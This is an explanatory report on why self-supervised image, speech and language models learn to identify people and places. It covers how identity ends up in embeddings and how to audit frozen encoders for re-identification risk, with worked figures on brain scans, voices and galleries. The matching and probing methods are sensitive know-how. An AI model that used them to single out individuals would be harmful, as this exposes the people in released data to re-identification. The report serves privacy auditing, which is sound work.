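# Identification abilities that self-supervised models acquire without being trained for them

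## What it means for a model to identify people and places without being trained to

Machine-learning models often learn to tell people or places apart even though their developers trained them to do something else, such as predict the next word of a text. For example, in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) used DINO-ViT, an image model trained only on ordinary photographs, to compare brain scans of 150 patients taken over several years. For 82.35% of the scans, the most similar other scan in the collection came from the same patient, compared with 0.68% expected from random guessing.

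Researchers have reported similar abilities for voices, faces, writing and the locations of photos. Arguments about these reports easily go wrong because "the model can identify people" may refer to several tasks, and "nobody trained it to" is more strictly true of some models than of others.

### Self-supervised training and embeddings

In self-supervised training, the target (what the model has to predict) comes from relationships already inherent in the data (Wittscher, 2026, *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision*) and not from human labels. Four forms of this training account for most of the models that matter for identification.

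Next-word prediction produces language models. The model reads the beginning of a text and gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of the word that actually followed. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be pieces of words.)

Masked prediction hides part of the input and has the model fill it in from the rest. Hondru, Croitoru and colleagues (2025) explain in *Masked Image Modeling* that the hidden part of an image may be pixels, patches or the model's internal description of a patch. The speech models wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn similarly, by predicting which sounds belong in short stretches of a recording that have been blanked out.

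A third method makes two altered versions of one image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The model is trained to give similar outputs for both versions. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also push the outputs for different images apart, but DINO, the method behind the brain-scan result, does not. As Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network on another view of the same image, and the teacher is a running average of the student.

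The last form matches images to captions, and its best-known product is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained on batches of N = 32,768 pairs. One network turns each image into a list of numbers and another does so for each caption. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between image i and caption j, multiplied by a scale that the model learns. The loss for image i is then

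−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

which is small when the image lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. Whether this counts as self-supervised is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues point to four earlier methods of the same type whose inventors called them unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Counting CLIP as self-supervised is reasonable, since nobody wrote the captions as training labels, but captions do contain names.

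The list of numbers a model computes for an input is called its embedding, or representation. DINO-ViT computes 768 numbers for each image. Inputs that the model treats as alike get embeddings that are close together, so anyone with access to the model can compare two recordings or two scans by measuring the distance between their embeddings. A model used this way, without further training, is called a frozen encoder. Bajar and colleagues ran 30 slices of each scan through the frozen DINO-ViT, averaged the 30 embeddings, and ranked all the other scans by distance. The encoder never learned anything about patients. Brains differ enough that 15 standard anatomical measurements, compared in the same way, matched 75% of the scans, and the embeddings preserved enough of these differences to match scans too.

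### Five tasks that go by the name of identification

Suppose a radio station receives an anonymous voice message. The station has one recording of each of its 40 employees and a frozen speech encoder that it can use to compare recordings. A set of known samples like this is called a gallery.

| Task | What the station wants to know |
|---|---|
| Verification | The caller claims to be a certain employee. Do the message and that employee's recording come from the same person? |
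| Closed-set identification | The caller must be one of the 40. Which one? |
| Open-set identification | The caller may be one of the 40 or a stranger. Is it an employee, and if so, which? |
| Linkage | A second anonymous message arrives. Did the same person leave both? |
| Attribute inference | Is the caller male or female, how old, and a native speaker of what language? |

*Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) treats open-set identification as the general case. The system scores the message against every recording in the gallery and names the person whose recording scores highest, but only if that score reaches a threshold τ. An evaluator has to report how often an employee's message gets the right name with a score of at least τ, and how often a stranger's message gets any name at all. Raising τ lowers both rates. Closed-set identification is the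 special case with no strangers and no threshold, so the system always names somebody.

That makes closed-set results easy to over-read. A system that picks the right employee 99 times in 100 may still identify every stranger who calls as an employee. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that most academic research on faces assumes a closed set while real deployments cannot, and connects this difference to false arrests in which the person the police were looking for was not in the gallery. An accuracy percentage also means little without the gallery size, because finding one voice among 40 is easier than finding it among 40,000.

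Linkage and identification can use exactly the same matching step. Bajar and colleagues distinguish them only by what the attacker already holds. If the reference scans carry names, linking a scan to one of them identifies the patient. Under the European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a person can be identifiable without being named, if someone can, by means reasonably likely to be used, distinguish them from others in a way that allows different treatment. The draft includes separate tests for whether a record is unique, whether it links to other records and whether it permits inferences about the individual. Failing one of the tests calls for further analysis but does not by itself make the data personal.

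Attribute inference has to be tested separately from linkage, because a model can do well at one and much worse at the other. In the brain-scan experiments, the encoder AnatCL matched 92% of scans to the right patient, but a classifier using its embeddings predicted recorded sex with a balanced accuracy of only 68% (guessing gives 50%). For another encoder, Brain-MRI-SSL, the figures were 58% for matching and 91% for sex.

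The same terms apply to places. Choosing which of 50 cities a photo shows is closed-set identification, and deciding whether two photos show the same street is linkage. A model may also predict coordinates, in which case the natural measure is the error in kilometres.

### Three grades of "not trained for it"

In the strictest grade, the training target contains no identity information. DINO belongs here, as do speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, whose targets are stretches of sound. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) froze 11 speech encoders and trained a small classifier (a probe) on their embeddings to pick the speaker out of 1,327. The speaker labels were used to train only the probe. It identified the right speaker in 96.5% of 200 test clips with wav2vec 2.0-Large,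 and in 99.5% with WavLM-Large, a newer encoder. Embeddings from models built to verify speakers gave 98% to 99% on the same clips. Each clip counts for half a percentage point, so these differences are too small to rank the top models reliably. The results do suggest that general encoders can come close to specialised ones on this task, at least for speakers included in the probe's training data.

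In the middle grade, which includes CLIP-style models, the training data contains names by accident. To build CLIP's training set, Radford and colleagues searched for images whose text matched one of 500,000 queries. The queries included the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, many of which are names of people and places. CLIP was not built to recognise faces, yet *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that it chose the right name from a list of 1,000 for 43.3% of celebrity photos, using only names it had learned in training. Radford and colleagues also list working out where a photo was taken among the tasks CLIP learned along the way.

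Language models belong in the same grade. Web text is full of bylines, signatures and usernames, and when a name follows the text that person wrote, predicting the next word means naming the author. Some of the training examples were therefore author identification, even though the developers did not intend to train the models for it.

How far a model was trained to identify people or places depends on its data as much as on its training method. Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned images, replaces people's names with words like "actor". *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) had to add named photos to that set before training CLIP models on it, to control which people the models had seen together with a name. Judging a claim about a CLIP-style model therefore requires knowing which captions it learned from.

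Developers also train some models specifically to identify people, such as commercial face recognition models and the speaker-verification models in Chiu and colleagues' comparison. These models are outside this report's subject, except as a reference point.

Some models are borderline cases because their training used no identity labels but did include objectives or targets related to identity. UniSpeech-SAT is a speech encoder whose self-supervised training includes an extra step meant to make it "speaker aware" without speaker labels. Its large version scored 96.5% in Chiu and colleagues' test, no better than wav2vec 2.0-Large. AnatCL was trained without patient identity labels, but its training used age and three anatomical descriptors of each brain. Bajar and colleagues found that these descriptors alone re-identify patients almost as well as the full embedding.

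### Information, ability and behaviour

Finding identity information in a model's embeddings does not show that the model can tell anyone who a person is. Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that also accepts sound, passes audio through 48 layers, each of which computes a new embedding. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, trained a simple probe on each layer to recognise the speakers in a standard set of read sentences. The probe at layer 6 was right 99.7% of the time, but accuracy fell to 1.6% by layer 24 and 0.4% at the last layer, close to the 0.2% expected by chance. The speaker's recorded sex remained almost perfectly readable through the last layer. An evaluator who looked only at that layer would have found almost no information about which person was speaking. Even the result at layer 6 does not show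 that Gemma recognises voices. Rahul and colleagues stress that a readable property may play no part in what the model goes on to produce.

The risk depends on what is shared. If a hospital releases embeddings of scans, the identifying information in them is enough to create a risk, because an outsider can do the matching. With a chatbot that returns only text, the risk depends on whether the model can use such information to produce an answer. This ability may be latent, appearing only when an evaluator looks for it with suitable instructions, examples or tools, a process called elicitation.

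A model's abilities can also differ from its everyday behaviour. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) repeats a test of Claude Opus 4.7 that the journalist Kelsey Piper described in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude answered that it knew nothing, but it reliably named Stevens when given a sample of Stevens's writing in a separate chat. This is one writer's informal experiment, but even a single success shows that an assistant's denial that it knows the user is weak evidence about what the model can do. Conversely, a model that names an author in a test may never do so in ordinary conversation, and someone worried about accidental disclosure would want to know how often it does.

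### Why a few weak clues can single a person out

A few facts about a person can together identify them, even if none does so alone. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their own work on re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous data, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace this idea to research at least 60 years old. Combining facts in this way could let a model pick out one person from traits such as sentence rhythm or the resonance of a voice, none of which is unique. The information in each fact can be measured in bits. A fact that is true of a share p of the population supplies −log₂ p bits, so a fact that halves the number of candidates supplies one bit. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, roughly 33 bits are enough to distinguish one person among 8 billion.

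The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, works through an example using figures from 2007, when identifying one person in the world took 32.6 bits. A birthday (day and month) supplies 8.51 bits. Living in US ZIP code 40203, which had 452 residents, supplies 23.81, and sex supplies one more. The total is 33.32, just over the amount needed. Dividing the 452 residents among 365 birthdays and two sexes confirms this, leaving on average fewer than one person per combination. The bits add up only if the facts are independent, so a star sign adds no bits once the birthday is known.

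The sum is a rule of thumb. Hayes (2014), in *Uniquely Me!*, reports the objection that nobody can prove a combination unique without a complete register of the population, so identification remains a matter of probability. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2024), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, found that a two-parameter statistical model predicts identification success in large populations much better than entropy-based rules.

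The 768 numbers in an embedding are not independent, so we can't simply add up their bits. Counting bits still helps put test results in proportion. Telling 150 patients apart takes about 7.2 bits, telling 1,327 speakers apart takes about 10.4, and picking one person out of a city of a million takes about 20. A perfect score on either of the first two tasks would not show whether the same embedding could do the third.

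## Why general training objectives produce identity information

Training rewards a model for using any information that improves its predictions. The identity of the speaker or writer often helps because one person affects every part of a sample. The same writer produces the first and last sentences of a letter, and the same voice runs through a recording. How much identity helps depends on the training objective, and sometimes on details of the set-up that developers chose for unrelated reasons.

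### Next-word prediction

Let x be the text so far, w the next word and a an author. If many authors contributed to the training text, the probability of the next word is

p(w | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(w | x, a).

The probability of the next word is an average of the probabilities that each possible author would write it, weighted by how likely that author is to have written the text so far. To predict well, a language model has to shift its predictions as the text makes some authors, or kinds of author, more likely than others, but it doesn't have to contain a list of authors or compute this average.

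The average loss, measured in bits, cannot fall below the conditional entropy H(W | X), which is the uncertainty about the next word that remains after reading the text so far. For a predictor that also received the author's name, the floor would be H(W | X, A). The difference between the two floors is the value of knowing the author:

H(W | X) − H(W | X, A) = I(W; A | X).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the next word and the author, given the text so far. Mutual information is symmetric, so if knowing the author makes the next word a tenth of a bit easier to predict on average, then seeing the next word provides an average of a tenth of a bit of information about the author. Summed over all the words of a text, these gains equal the information that the whole text contains about its author.

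Language models usually have to infer the author from the text itself, and the benefit of doing so grows with the length of the text. An ideal predictor that starts with 33,000 equally likely authors loses at most log₂ 33,000, or about 15 bits, over the whole text compared with a predictor that knows the author from the start. A predictor that ignored the evidence about authorship would keep losing a little at every word.

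If each word supplied 0.1 bit of information about its author (an illustrative figure, not a measured one) and the clues were independent, 150 words would supply 15 bits, enough to single out one author among 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Real clues overlap, however. If "colour" has already suggested a British writer, "favourite" two lines later adds very little. Clues that thousands of people share can narrow the field to a group but never to a person, and some evidence comes from the topic, which changes when the same author writes about something else. The 150 words could therefore supply well under 15 bits, even if the first few were very informative.

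The formula also requires that the predictor has learned each author's habits. A model can learn them for a columnist with thousands of articles online, but can hardly do so for someone with three forum posts. For that person, most of the available gain comes from traits shared with other writers, such as profession or native language. Attribute inference should therefore work for many more people than naming from memory.

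The LessWrong essay *Truesight* makes a similar argument without the mathematics, but also calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. The derivation does not support this stronger claim, because it shows only that knowing the author helps predict the next token, and grammar and topic may well help more. The essay also describes most of the existing evidence for the ability as anecdotal.

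### Contrastive training rewards whatever stays the same

CLIP's loss, given in the previous section, is a version of InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced for sound, images and text. The formula stays the same, but s(i, i) now compares two views of one sample, and the other terms of the sum compare a view with N − 1 other samples, called negatives. L is the loss on a multiple-choice question with N options, so random guessing gives a loss of log N. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log N − L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views. To lower the loss, the embeddings have to contain information that the views share.

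Two stretches of one recording usually contain different words, so the words help little in matching them. The voice helps more because it is the same in both and differs from most of the voices among the negatives. Similarly, two crops of one holiday photo may both show part of the same face, or the same building in the same light. Microphone hiss and a camera's colour cast also stay constant, so training rewards the model for using them too.

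Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the 2018 paper's method, applied this loss to speech. One network computes an embedding for every 10 milliseconds of sound, and a second network summarises the embeddings so far. The model must use this summary to pick out the true embeddings of the next 12 steps from among negatives. Van den Oord and colleagues trained the model on 100 hours of audiobooks read by 251 people, then fitted a linear classifier to the summaries to identify the reader.

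A linear classifier identified speakers correctly 97.4% of the time using features from a network trained only to predict audio a tenth of a second ahead. Its accuracy was 1.87% with the same network before training and 17.6% with standard hand-designed sound features. A network trained on speaker labels reached 98.5%. The recordings already contained the identity information, and training the network to predict audio put that information in a form that a linear classifier could use.

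### How the choice of negatives changes the result

If all the negatives come from the same speaker as the target, the voice doesn't help a model tell the target from the negatives. Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, predicted that drawing negatives from the same recording would therefore encourage a model to learn speech sounds and discourage it from learning who is speaking.

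The 2018 paper had already compared different choices of negatives, but it measured only how well the model identified phones (individual speech sounds such as "b" or "ee"). Phone accuracy was 64.6% with negatives from mixed speakers and 65.5% with negatives from the same speaker. When van den Oord and colleagues excluded negatives from the current recording, accuracy fell to 57.3% and 64.6%, respectively. The larger drop with mixed speakers suggests that the model could then rely more on the voice and less on the phones. This evidence is indirect because the comparison did not measure speaker accuracy.

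In *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020) trained four models on the same 960 hours of audiobooks and tested them with linear classifiers on a different set of recordings, from 259 speakers. Two of the models used contrastive predictive coding (CPC) with the same architecture but different negatives, the incorrect samples a model learns to tell apart from the true one. The other two predicted the sound spectrum directly, one for future moments and one for masked stretches.

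| Training objective | Speaker error | Phone error |
|---|---|---|
| CPC, negatives from mixed speakers | 8.6% | 34.9% |
| CPC, negatives from the same recording | 40.6% | 32.8% |
| Predicting future sound | 8.6% | 33.2% |
| Filling in masked sound | 8.9% | 33.0% |

Switching from mixed negatives to negatives from the same recording raised the speaker error almost fivefold. More training data did not close the gap, and at about 6,000 hours the errors were 6.8% and 40.5%, respectively. The low speaker errors of the two objectives that predict the spectrum also fit the explanation, because these objectives have no negatives and a model needs information about the voice to reproduce a sound.

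The paper overstates its result when it says that speaker information is never useful with same-recording negatives and is thus not learned. With an error of 40.6%, the classifier still named the right person out of 259 about 59% of the time, while guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the simple account. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined CPC-big, a larger model whose negatives all came from the same speaker as the target. A linear classifier using a single 10-millisecond frame still chose among 40 speakers with an error of 0.45%. Liu and colleagues write that this remains to be explained. The test was easier than the one with 259 speakers, so the two error rates are not comparable, but CPC-big clearly retains a lot of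 speaker information even though its training did not directly reward this.

Two explanations seem plausible, though Liu and colleagues did not test either. First, *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing* (2021) describes CPC-big's negatives as drawn from other utterances. Features that vary between one person's recordings, such as vocal effort or distance from the microphone, would then help the model pick the right option, and these features also vary between people. Second, information about the voice helps in interpreting sounds, since the same resonances can make one vowel when a child speaks and another when a man does. This information can therefore help predict the next sound even if every option has the same voice.

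The number of negatives seems to matter much less than their source. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) tested different numbers with MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a long queue of negatives from earlier batches. Increasing the number from 256 to 65,536 lowered the equal error rate on a standard verification test only from 9.35% to 8.71%. A long queue nearly always includes some clips from the target's own speaker, which should weaken the reward for learning voices. But with 5,994 speakers in the training set, these clips account for only about 0.017% of the pairs. Using speaker labels to remove them improved the best result from 8.49% to 7.92%.

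### Augmentations and what they leave alone

Augmentations are random alterations, such as recolouring an image or adding noise to a recording, that make two views differ. When they change a feature between views, the model gains less from learning it. In Lepage and Dehak's experiments, SimCLR trained without augmentation had an equal error rate of 23.11%. Adding background noise and echo, chosen separately for each view, cut this to 9.05%. For DINO, which uses no negatives, the error fell from 28.91% to 6.04%.

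Noise makes the room and the microphone less useful for matching two stretches of one recording, so training rewards the model more for using the voice. Lepage and Dehak checked this by using speaker labels to pair stretches from different recordings of the same person. SimCLR's error dropped again, to 3.66%, which suggests that ordinary noise and echo had removed only part of the influence of recording conditions. Lepage and Dehak were trying to build good speaker recognisers, so their error rates do not measure how much identity information a general-purpose model acquires by accident.

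von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give a mathematical account of what contrastive training keeps. They suppose that hidden factors of two kinds produce each image. Content c is whatever augmentation never changes, and style s is whatever it may change. An encoder g is then trained on pairs of views x and x̃ to minimise

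E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is small when both views get the same embedding. The second is an entropy term that favors spread-out embeddings. InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows. Under some technical assumptions, the best possible encoder satisfies g(x) = h(c) for an invertible function h, so the embedding contains all of the content and nothing else. Any dependence on style would make the two views' embeddings differ, and dropping part of the content would leave the embeddings less spread out than possible.

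By this definition, a person's identity is content whenever no augmentation turns one person into another. Cropping, recolouring and adding noise do not normally do that. The developer does not have to decide to keep identity, and may be thinking only about recognising objects.

In practice, training falls short of the theorem, as von Kügelgen and colleagues found with computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. When small crops were the only augmentation, the background colour could be recovered perfectly from the embeddings, but the score for the kind of object was 0.14, about chance for seven kinds. Both were the same across the views of an image, but the colour alone was apparently enough to match them. When colour distortion was added, the score for the kind of object rose to 1.00 and the score for background colour fell to 0.02. Similarly, a model trained on speech recordings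 can encode the microphone at the expense of the voice.

The theorem gives developers less assurance that disguising identity during training will remove it from the embeddings. In a simulation where style depended partly on content, an evaluator could still predict 80% of the variation in style from the embeddings, even though augmentation had changed the style throughout training. Traits that an augmentation changes may still be predictable from traits it leaves unchanged.

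### Filling in masked speech

To restore a missing piece of a recording exactly, a model must predict both what was said and how the speaker would have sounded saying it. The surrounding speech contains the speaker's pitch and timbre, so a model that detects them can fill the gap more accurately.

HuBERT has an easier target. Its developers first sort short frames of sound into clusters, and the model then predicts the cluster number yₜ of each masked frame t. With M as the set of masked frames, the loss is

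L = Σ_{t ∈ M} −log p(yₜ | the unmasked sound).

If "ah" from a deep voice and "ah" from a high voice fall into the same cluster, the model does not have to predict the difference between them, so training does less to encourage it to encode speaker information. It still encodes some. The first round of clustering uses features of the sound that depend partly on the voice, while later rounds use the previous model's embeddings. Information about the voice can also help the model interpret the sounds around the gap.

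The evidence that clustered training targets reduce identity information is mixed. In probing experiments by Chiu and colleagues, a classifier on frozen HuBERT-Base embeddings correctly identified 71.7% of validation clips, compared with 81.6% for wav2vec 2.0-Base. The Large versions scored about the same, at 95.2% for HuBERT and 94.9% for wav2vec 2.0. Clustering may matter less in bigger models, but HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 also differ in ways other than their targets.

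Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Self-Supervised Learning for Speech Recognition Benefit Speaker Recognition?*, kept the training data and masking the same and changed the objective. HuBERT had the lowest equal error rate in speaker verification, at 0.84%, compared with 0.973% for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.979% for a model that reconstructed the sound spectrum. Even when the targets were phoneme labels, which are not designed to carry information about the speaker, the error rate was only 0.867%.

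This is weaker evidence against the idea that the target matters than it looks, because the test was not designed to measure what the pre-trained model already contained. Chen and colleagues added a speaker-verification network, trained it on labelled speakers, and then updated the pre-trained model as well. The same kind of network gets 1.01% from ordinary sound features without a pre-trained model. While Chen and colleagues kept the pre-trained model frozen, most of the useful speaker information came from its earliest layers. Deeper layers contributed more when the targets were clusters of raw sound features, as the explanation would predict.

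A model trained to match whole recordings can be better at identifying speakers but worse at recognising phones than models trained to predict masked speech. Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, compared a DINO speech model, which matches whole recordings, with five masked-prediction models. DINO identified speakers with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 62.2% to 92.9% for the others. Its phone error rate was 33.8%, while theirs were 4.3% to 5.7%. The training objective probably explains much of the difference, but DINO also had a different architecture and was trained on interviews, which are closer to the speaker test than the audiobooks used to train several of the other models.

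### Names in captions

In caption matching, a name can distinguish the right caption from the wrong ones. Suppose a photo shows a woman opening a library, and 16 captions in CLIP's batch of 32,768 describe a woman opening a building. A model that recognises only the scene can at best narrow the choice to those 16, which leaves a loss of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the right caption names the woman and the model has learned to connect her face with her name, it can reduce that loss by up to 4 bits.

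Each caption that names a person works as an identity label. If a politician's name appears with 500 photos, training pulls the embeddings of all 500 towards the embedding of the name, and so towards each other. People who are never named in captions have no such labels, but features that separate the faces of named people may still help to separate theirs. This happens in commercial face recognition, where most of the people a system is used on were not in its training data.

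Place names in captions also reward encoders for learning the locations of streets and landmarks, a reward that image-only training lacks. Replacing names with generic words, as Conceptual Captions does, removes the direct reward for recognising a person. An indirect reward remains, because recognising a face can still help identify an occupation or event that the caption mentions.

### Useful information can be hard to read out

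If these arguments about what lowers the loss are right, identity should become easier to read as the loss falls. Chung and colleagues' 2020 comparison measured loss and speaker error in 15 snapshots of each model taken during training. The correlation between the two was 0.950 for predicting future sound, 0.847 for masked sound, 0.762 for CPC with mixed negatives and −0.071 for CPC with negatives from the same recording. Continued training alone, which might lower both loss and speaker error, would not explain why the correlation disappears in the one model whose loss would fall little from learning voices.

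A lower loss does not guarantee that a simple classifier can find the information. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, the function h may be any invertible function, however complicated, so an embedding could contain a person's full identity even if a linear probe or a distance comparison failed to detect it. CPC provides a mild example with phones, where replacing the linear classifier with one that had a single hidden layer raised accuracy from 64.6% to 72.5%.

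In the models that Liu and colleagues studied, speaker information was unusually easy to separate from phone information. They had guessed that voices and phones would occupy separate directions in the embedding, because the two vary independently in speech. In CPC-big, they measured how closely each of the 20 main speaker directions lined up with its nearest phone direction, and the average was 0.13 on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

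## Measuring identity in a frozen representation

Tests can underestimate or overestimate how much identity information an encoder holds. A probe on the wrong layer may detect none even when the encoder holds a great deal, and a nearest-neighbour search may match two photos of a person only because the same camera took them a minute apart. Most of the work in auditing a frozen encoder is ruling out such errors. Refusals, which complicate tests of chatbots, are not a problem here, because an encoder returns numbers for any input.

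### Setting up the test

An audit starts by stating who the attacker is and what they have. For each scenario, *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) lists what the attacker knows beforehand and what leaks. Bajar and colleagues, whose brain-scan audit is the worked example below, assume that a hospital releases embeddings without the scans. Their attacker has the embeddings, the public encoder that produced them and some other scans, a few of which may show the same patients. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* assumes a stronger attacker, who can look up information on everyone in the target population. Success under that assumption is weak evidence that an attacker with a few hundred scans from one clinic would also succeed.

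Next, the evaluator chooses people who were not in the encoder's training data, since an encoder may have memorised its training samples. A probe that predicts a trait such as sex must also be tested on people outside its own training set, because otherwise it can recognise the person and repeat the label. A probe that names people needs training samples of everyone it is supposed to name, so the evaluator has to separate sessions instead, for example by training on Monday's recordings and testing on Thursday's.

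Separate sessions also matter for nearest-neighbour tests, because two samples from one session share the room, the microphone or camera, the lighting and perhaps the effects of a cold, any of which can produce a match.

The evaluator then extracts embeddings from every layer, since identity information can fade from one layer to the next, as it did in Gemma-4-12B. Picking the best of that model's 48 layers by their test results would exaggerate the accuracy, so the evaluator should choose the layer using data from a separate group of people.

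### Scoring and baselines

Nearest-neighbour matching comes first because it needs no training and no labels. The result depends on how one measures distance. Bajar and colleagues mainly used the Canberra distance, which divides the difference in each coordinate by the coordinate's size:

d(z, z′) = Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (|zₖ| + |z′ₖ|).

On one set of scans, replacing a distance that gives small coordinates as much weight as large ones with cosine similarity (which compares the angle between two embeddings) lowered the matching accuracy of the encoder 3D-Neuro-SimCLR from 66% to 48%, but raised that of Brain-MRI-SSL from 58% to 65%. An audit that tries only one distance can therefore understate the identification risk and rank two encoders in the wrong order.

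A linear probe can do better than any fixed distance, because it learns which directions in the embedding separate people and ignores the rest. A non-linear probe can also find information that no linear combination of coordinates reveals, but it memorises its training data more easily, so it needs the controls described below.

These accuracies mean little without baselines. Chance is the easiest to compute. A baseline using simple features, such as average pitch or raw pixels, shows whether the encoder improves on a much cruder method. An untrained network with the same architecture shows whether training made the difference, as it did for contrastive predictive coding. A good score from an untrained network weakens the claim that a model learned to identify people, but it doesn't make the embeddings any safer to release.

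Finally, the audit should report uncertainty based on the number of people, not the number of samples, because ten recordings of one unusual voice are closer to one observation than to ten. The choice of gallery adds more uncertainty. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) used 11 gallery sizes from 21 to 22,024 speakers, drew each gallery five times, and computed a separate success rate for each of 4,949 test speakers. Many of these rates were close to 0 or 1, so an average would have described few of the speakers.

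### What each measure answers

Let s be the similarity score of a pair of samples. At a threshold τ, the true match rate and the false match rate are

TMR(τ) = P(s ≥ τ | same person) and FMR(τ) = P(s ≥ τ | different people).

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 accuracy | Share of queries whose closest match in the gallery is the right person | How often is the best match right, in a gallery of this size? |
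| Equal error rate (EER) | Error rate at the τ where FMR = 1 − TMR | How well do scores separate the two kinds of pair overall? |
| TMR at a fixed FMR | Share of genuine pairs accepted when τ admits a stated share of impostors | How many people can an attacker find while keeping false matches rare? |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracies for each group | How well does the embedding reveal a trait, if the groups differ in size? |
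| Linkability (D) | Average confidence that a genuine pair's score gives, above even odds | How sure could an attacker be that a genuine match is genuine? |

The EER is convenient for comparing systems, but an attacker has no reason to use its threshold, and *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) equates the EER with the worst policy an attacker could choose. Balanced accuracy keeps an imbalanced sample from inflating a classifier's score. In one of the brain-scan sets, 58.7% of the patients are women, so a classifier that labels every patient female has an accuracy of 58.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

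Linkability takes more explaining. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, developed it to test whether someone could link the protected fingerprints or faces of one person across two databases. It is defined as

D = ∫ p(t | same) [P(same | t) − P(different | t)]₊ dt,

where t is a score and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. An evaluator can estimate p(t | same) and p(t | different) from pairs whose identities are known. Write LR(t) for the ratio of the first to the second, and ω for the odds that a pair is genuine before anyone looks at its score. By Bayes' theorem,

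P(same | t) = ω·LR(t) / (1 + ω·LR(t)).

Suppose a score is three times as common among genuine pairs as among impostors. With even odds (ω = 1), a pair with this score has a 75% chance of being genuine, and the bracket equals 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. D averages the bracket over all genuine pairs. It is 0 if the two score distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. Unlike measures based on a single threshold, D still works when genuine pairs cluster at middling scores, as *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) notes in its comparison of metrics.

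The even odds are a strong assumption. If one person in a database of N is the right one, ω is 1/(N − 1), so even odds correspond to a database of two people. With 69 people, the score from the example would give only a 4% chance of a genuine match and contribute nothing to D. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend even odds when the true odds are unknown, because this is the worst case for privacy. A value of 0.9 on that basis does not mean that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding someone in a large collection. (Dufour and colleagues also report "linkability", but theirs is the share of attempts in which the right speaker ranks first.)

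### Gallery size

Even a false match rate of 1% produces many false matches when the gallery is large. If someone compares an unknown voice with the voices of a million strangers at that threshold, about 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 of them will match. If the right person is also in the gallery and matches, the results will contain one correct name and about 10,000 wrong ones. With 40 strangers, the expected number of false matches is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is about a third if the comparisons are independent.

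A small dataset can't establish that a false match rate is below one in a million. The 69 people in MIRIAD, one of the two sets of brain scans, form only 2,346 pairs. Their 708 scans yield almost 247,000 impostor comparisons (between scans of different people), but these compare each pair of people about a hundred times on average.

Rank-1 accuracy also falls as galleries grow. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises the research on faces, which finds that genuine scores stay about the same while a bigger gallery is more likely to contain a close lookalike. With simulated biometric features, *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, to below 15% at 64,000 people. The rate of decline varies with the method. Rocher and colleagues found that the accuracy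 of authorship attribution dropped quickly once the population exceeded 100 to 1,000 people.

Audits should therefore report accuracy at several gallery sizes, which takes little extra work, and be careful about extrapolating beyond the largest one. Real systems can be far larger than the galleries used in research. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), research benchmarks typically contain thousands of identities, while India's Aadhaar system holds biometric data on over 1.4 billion people.

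### Five encoders and two sets of brain scans

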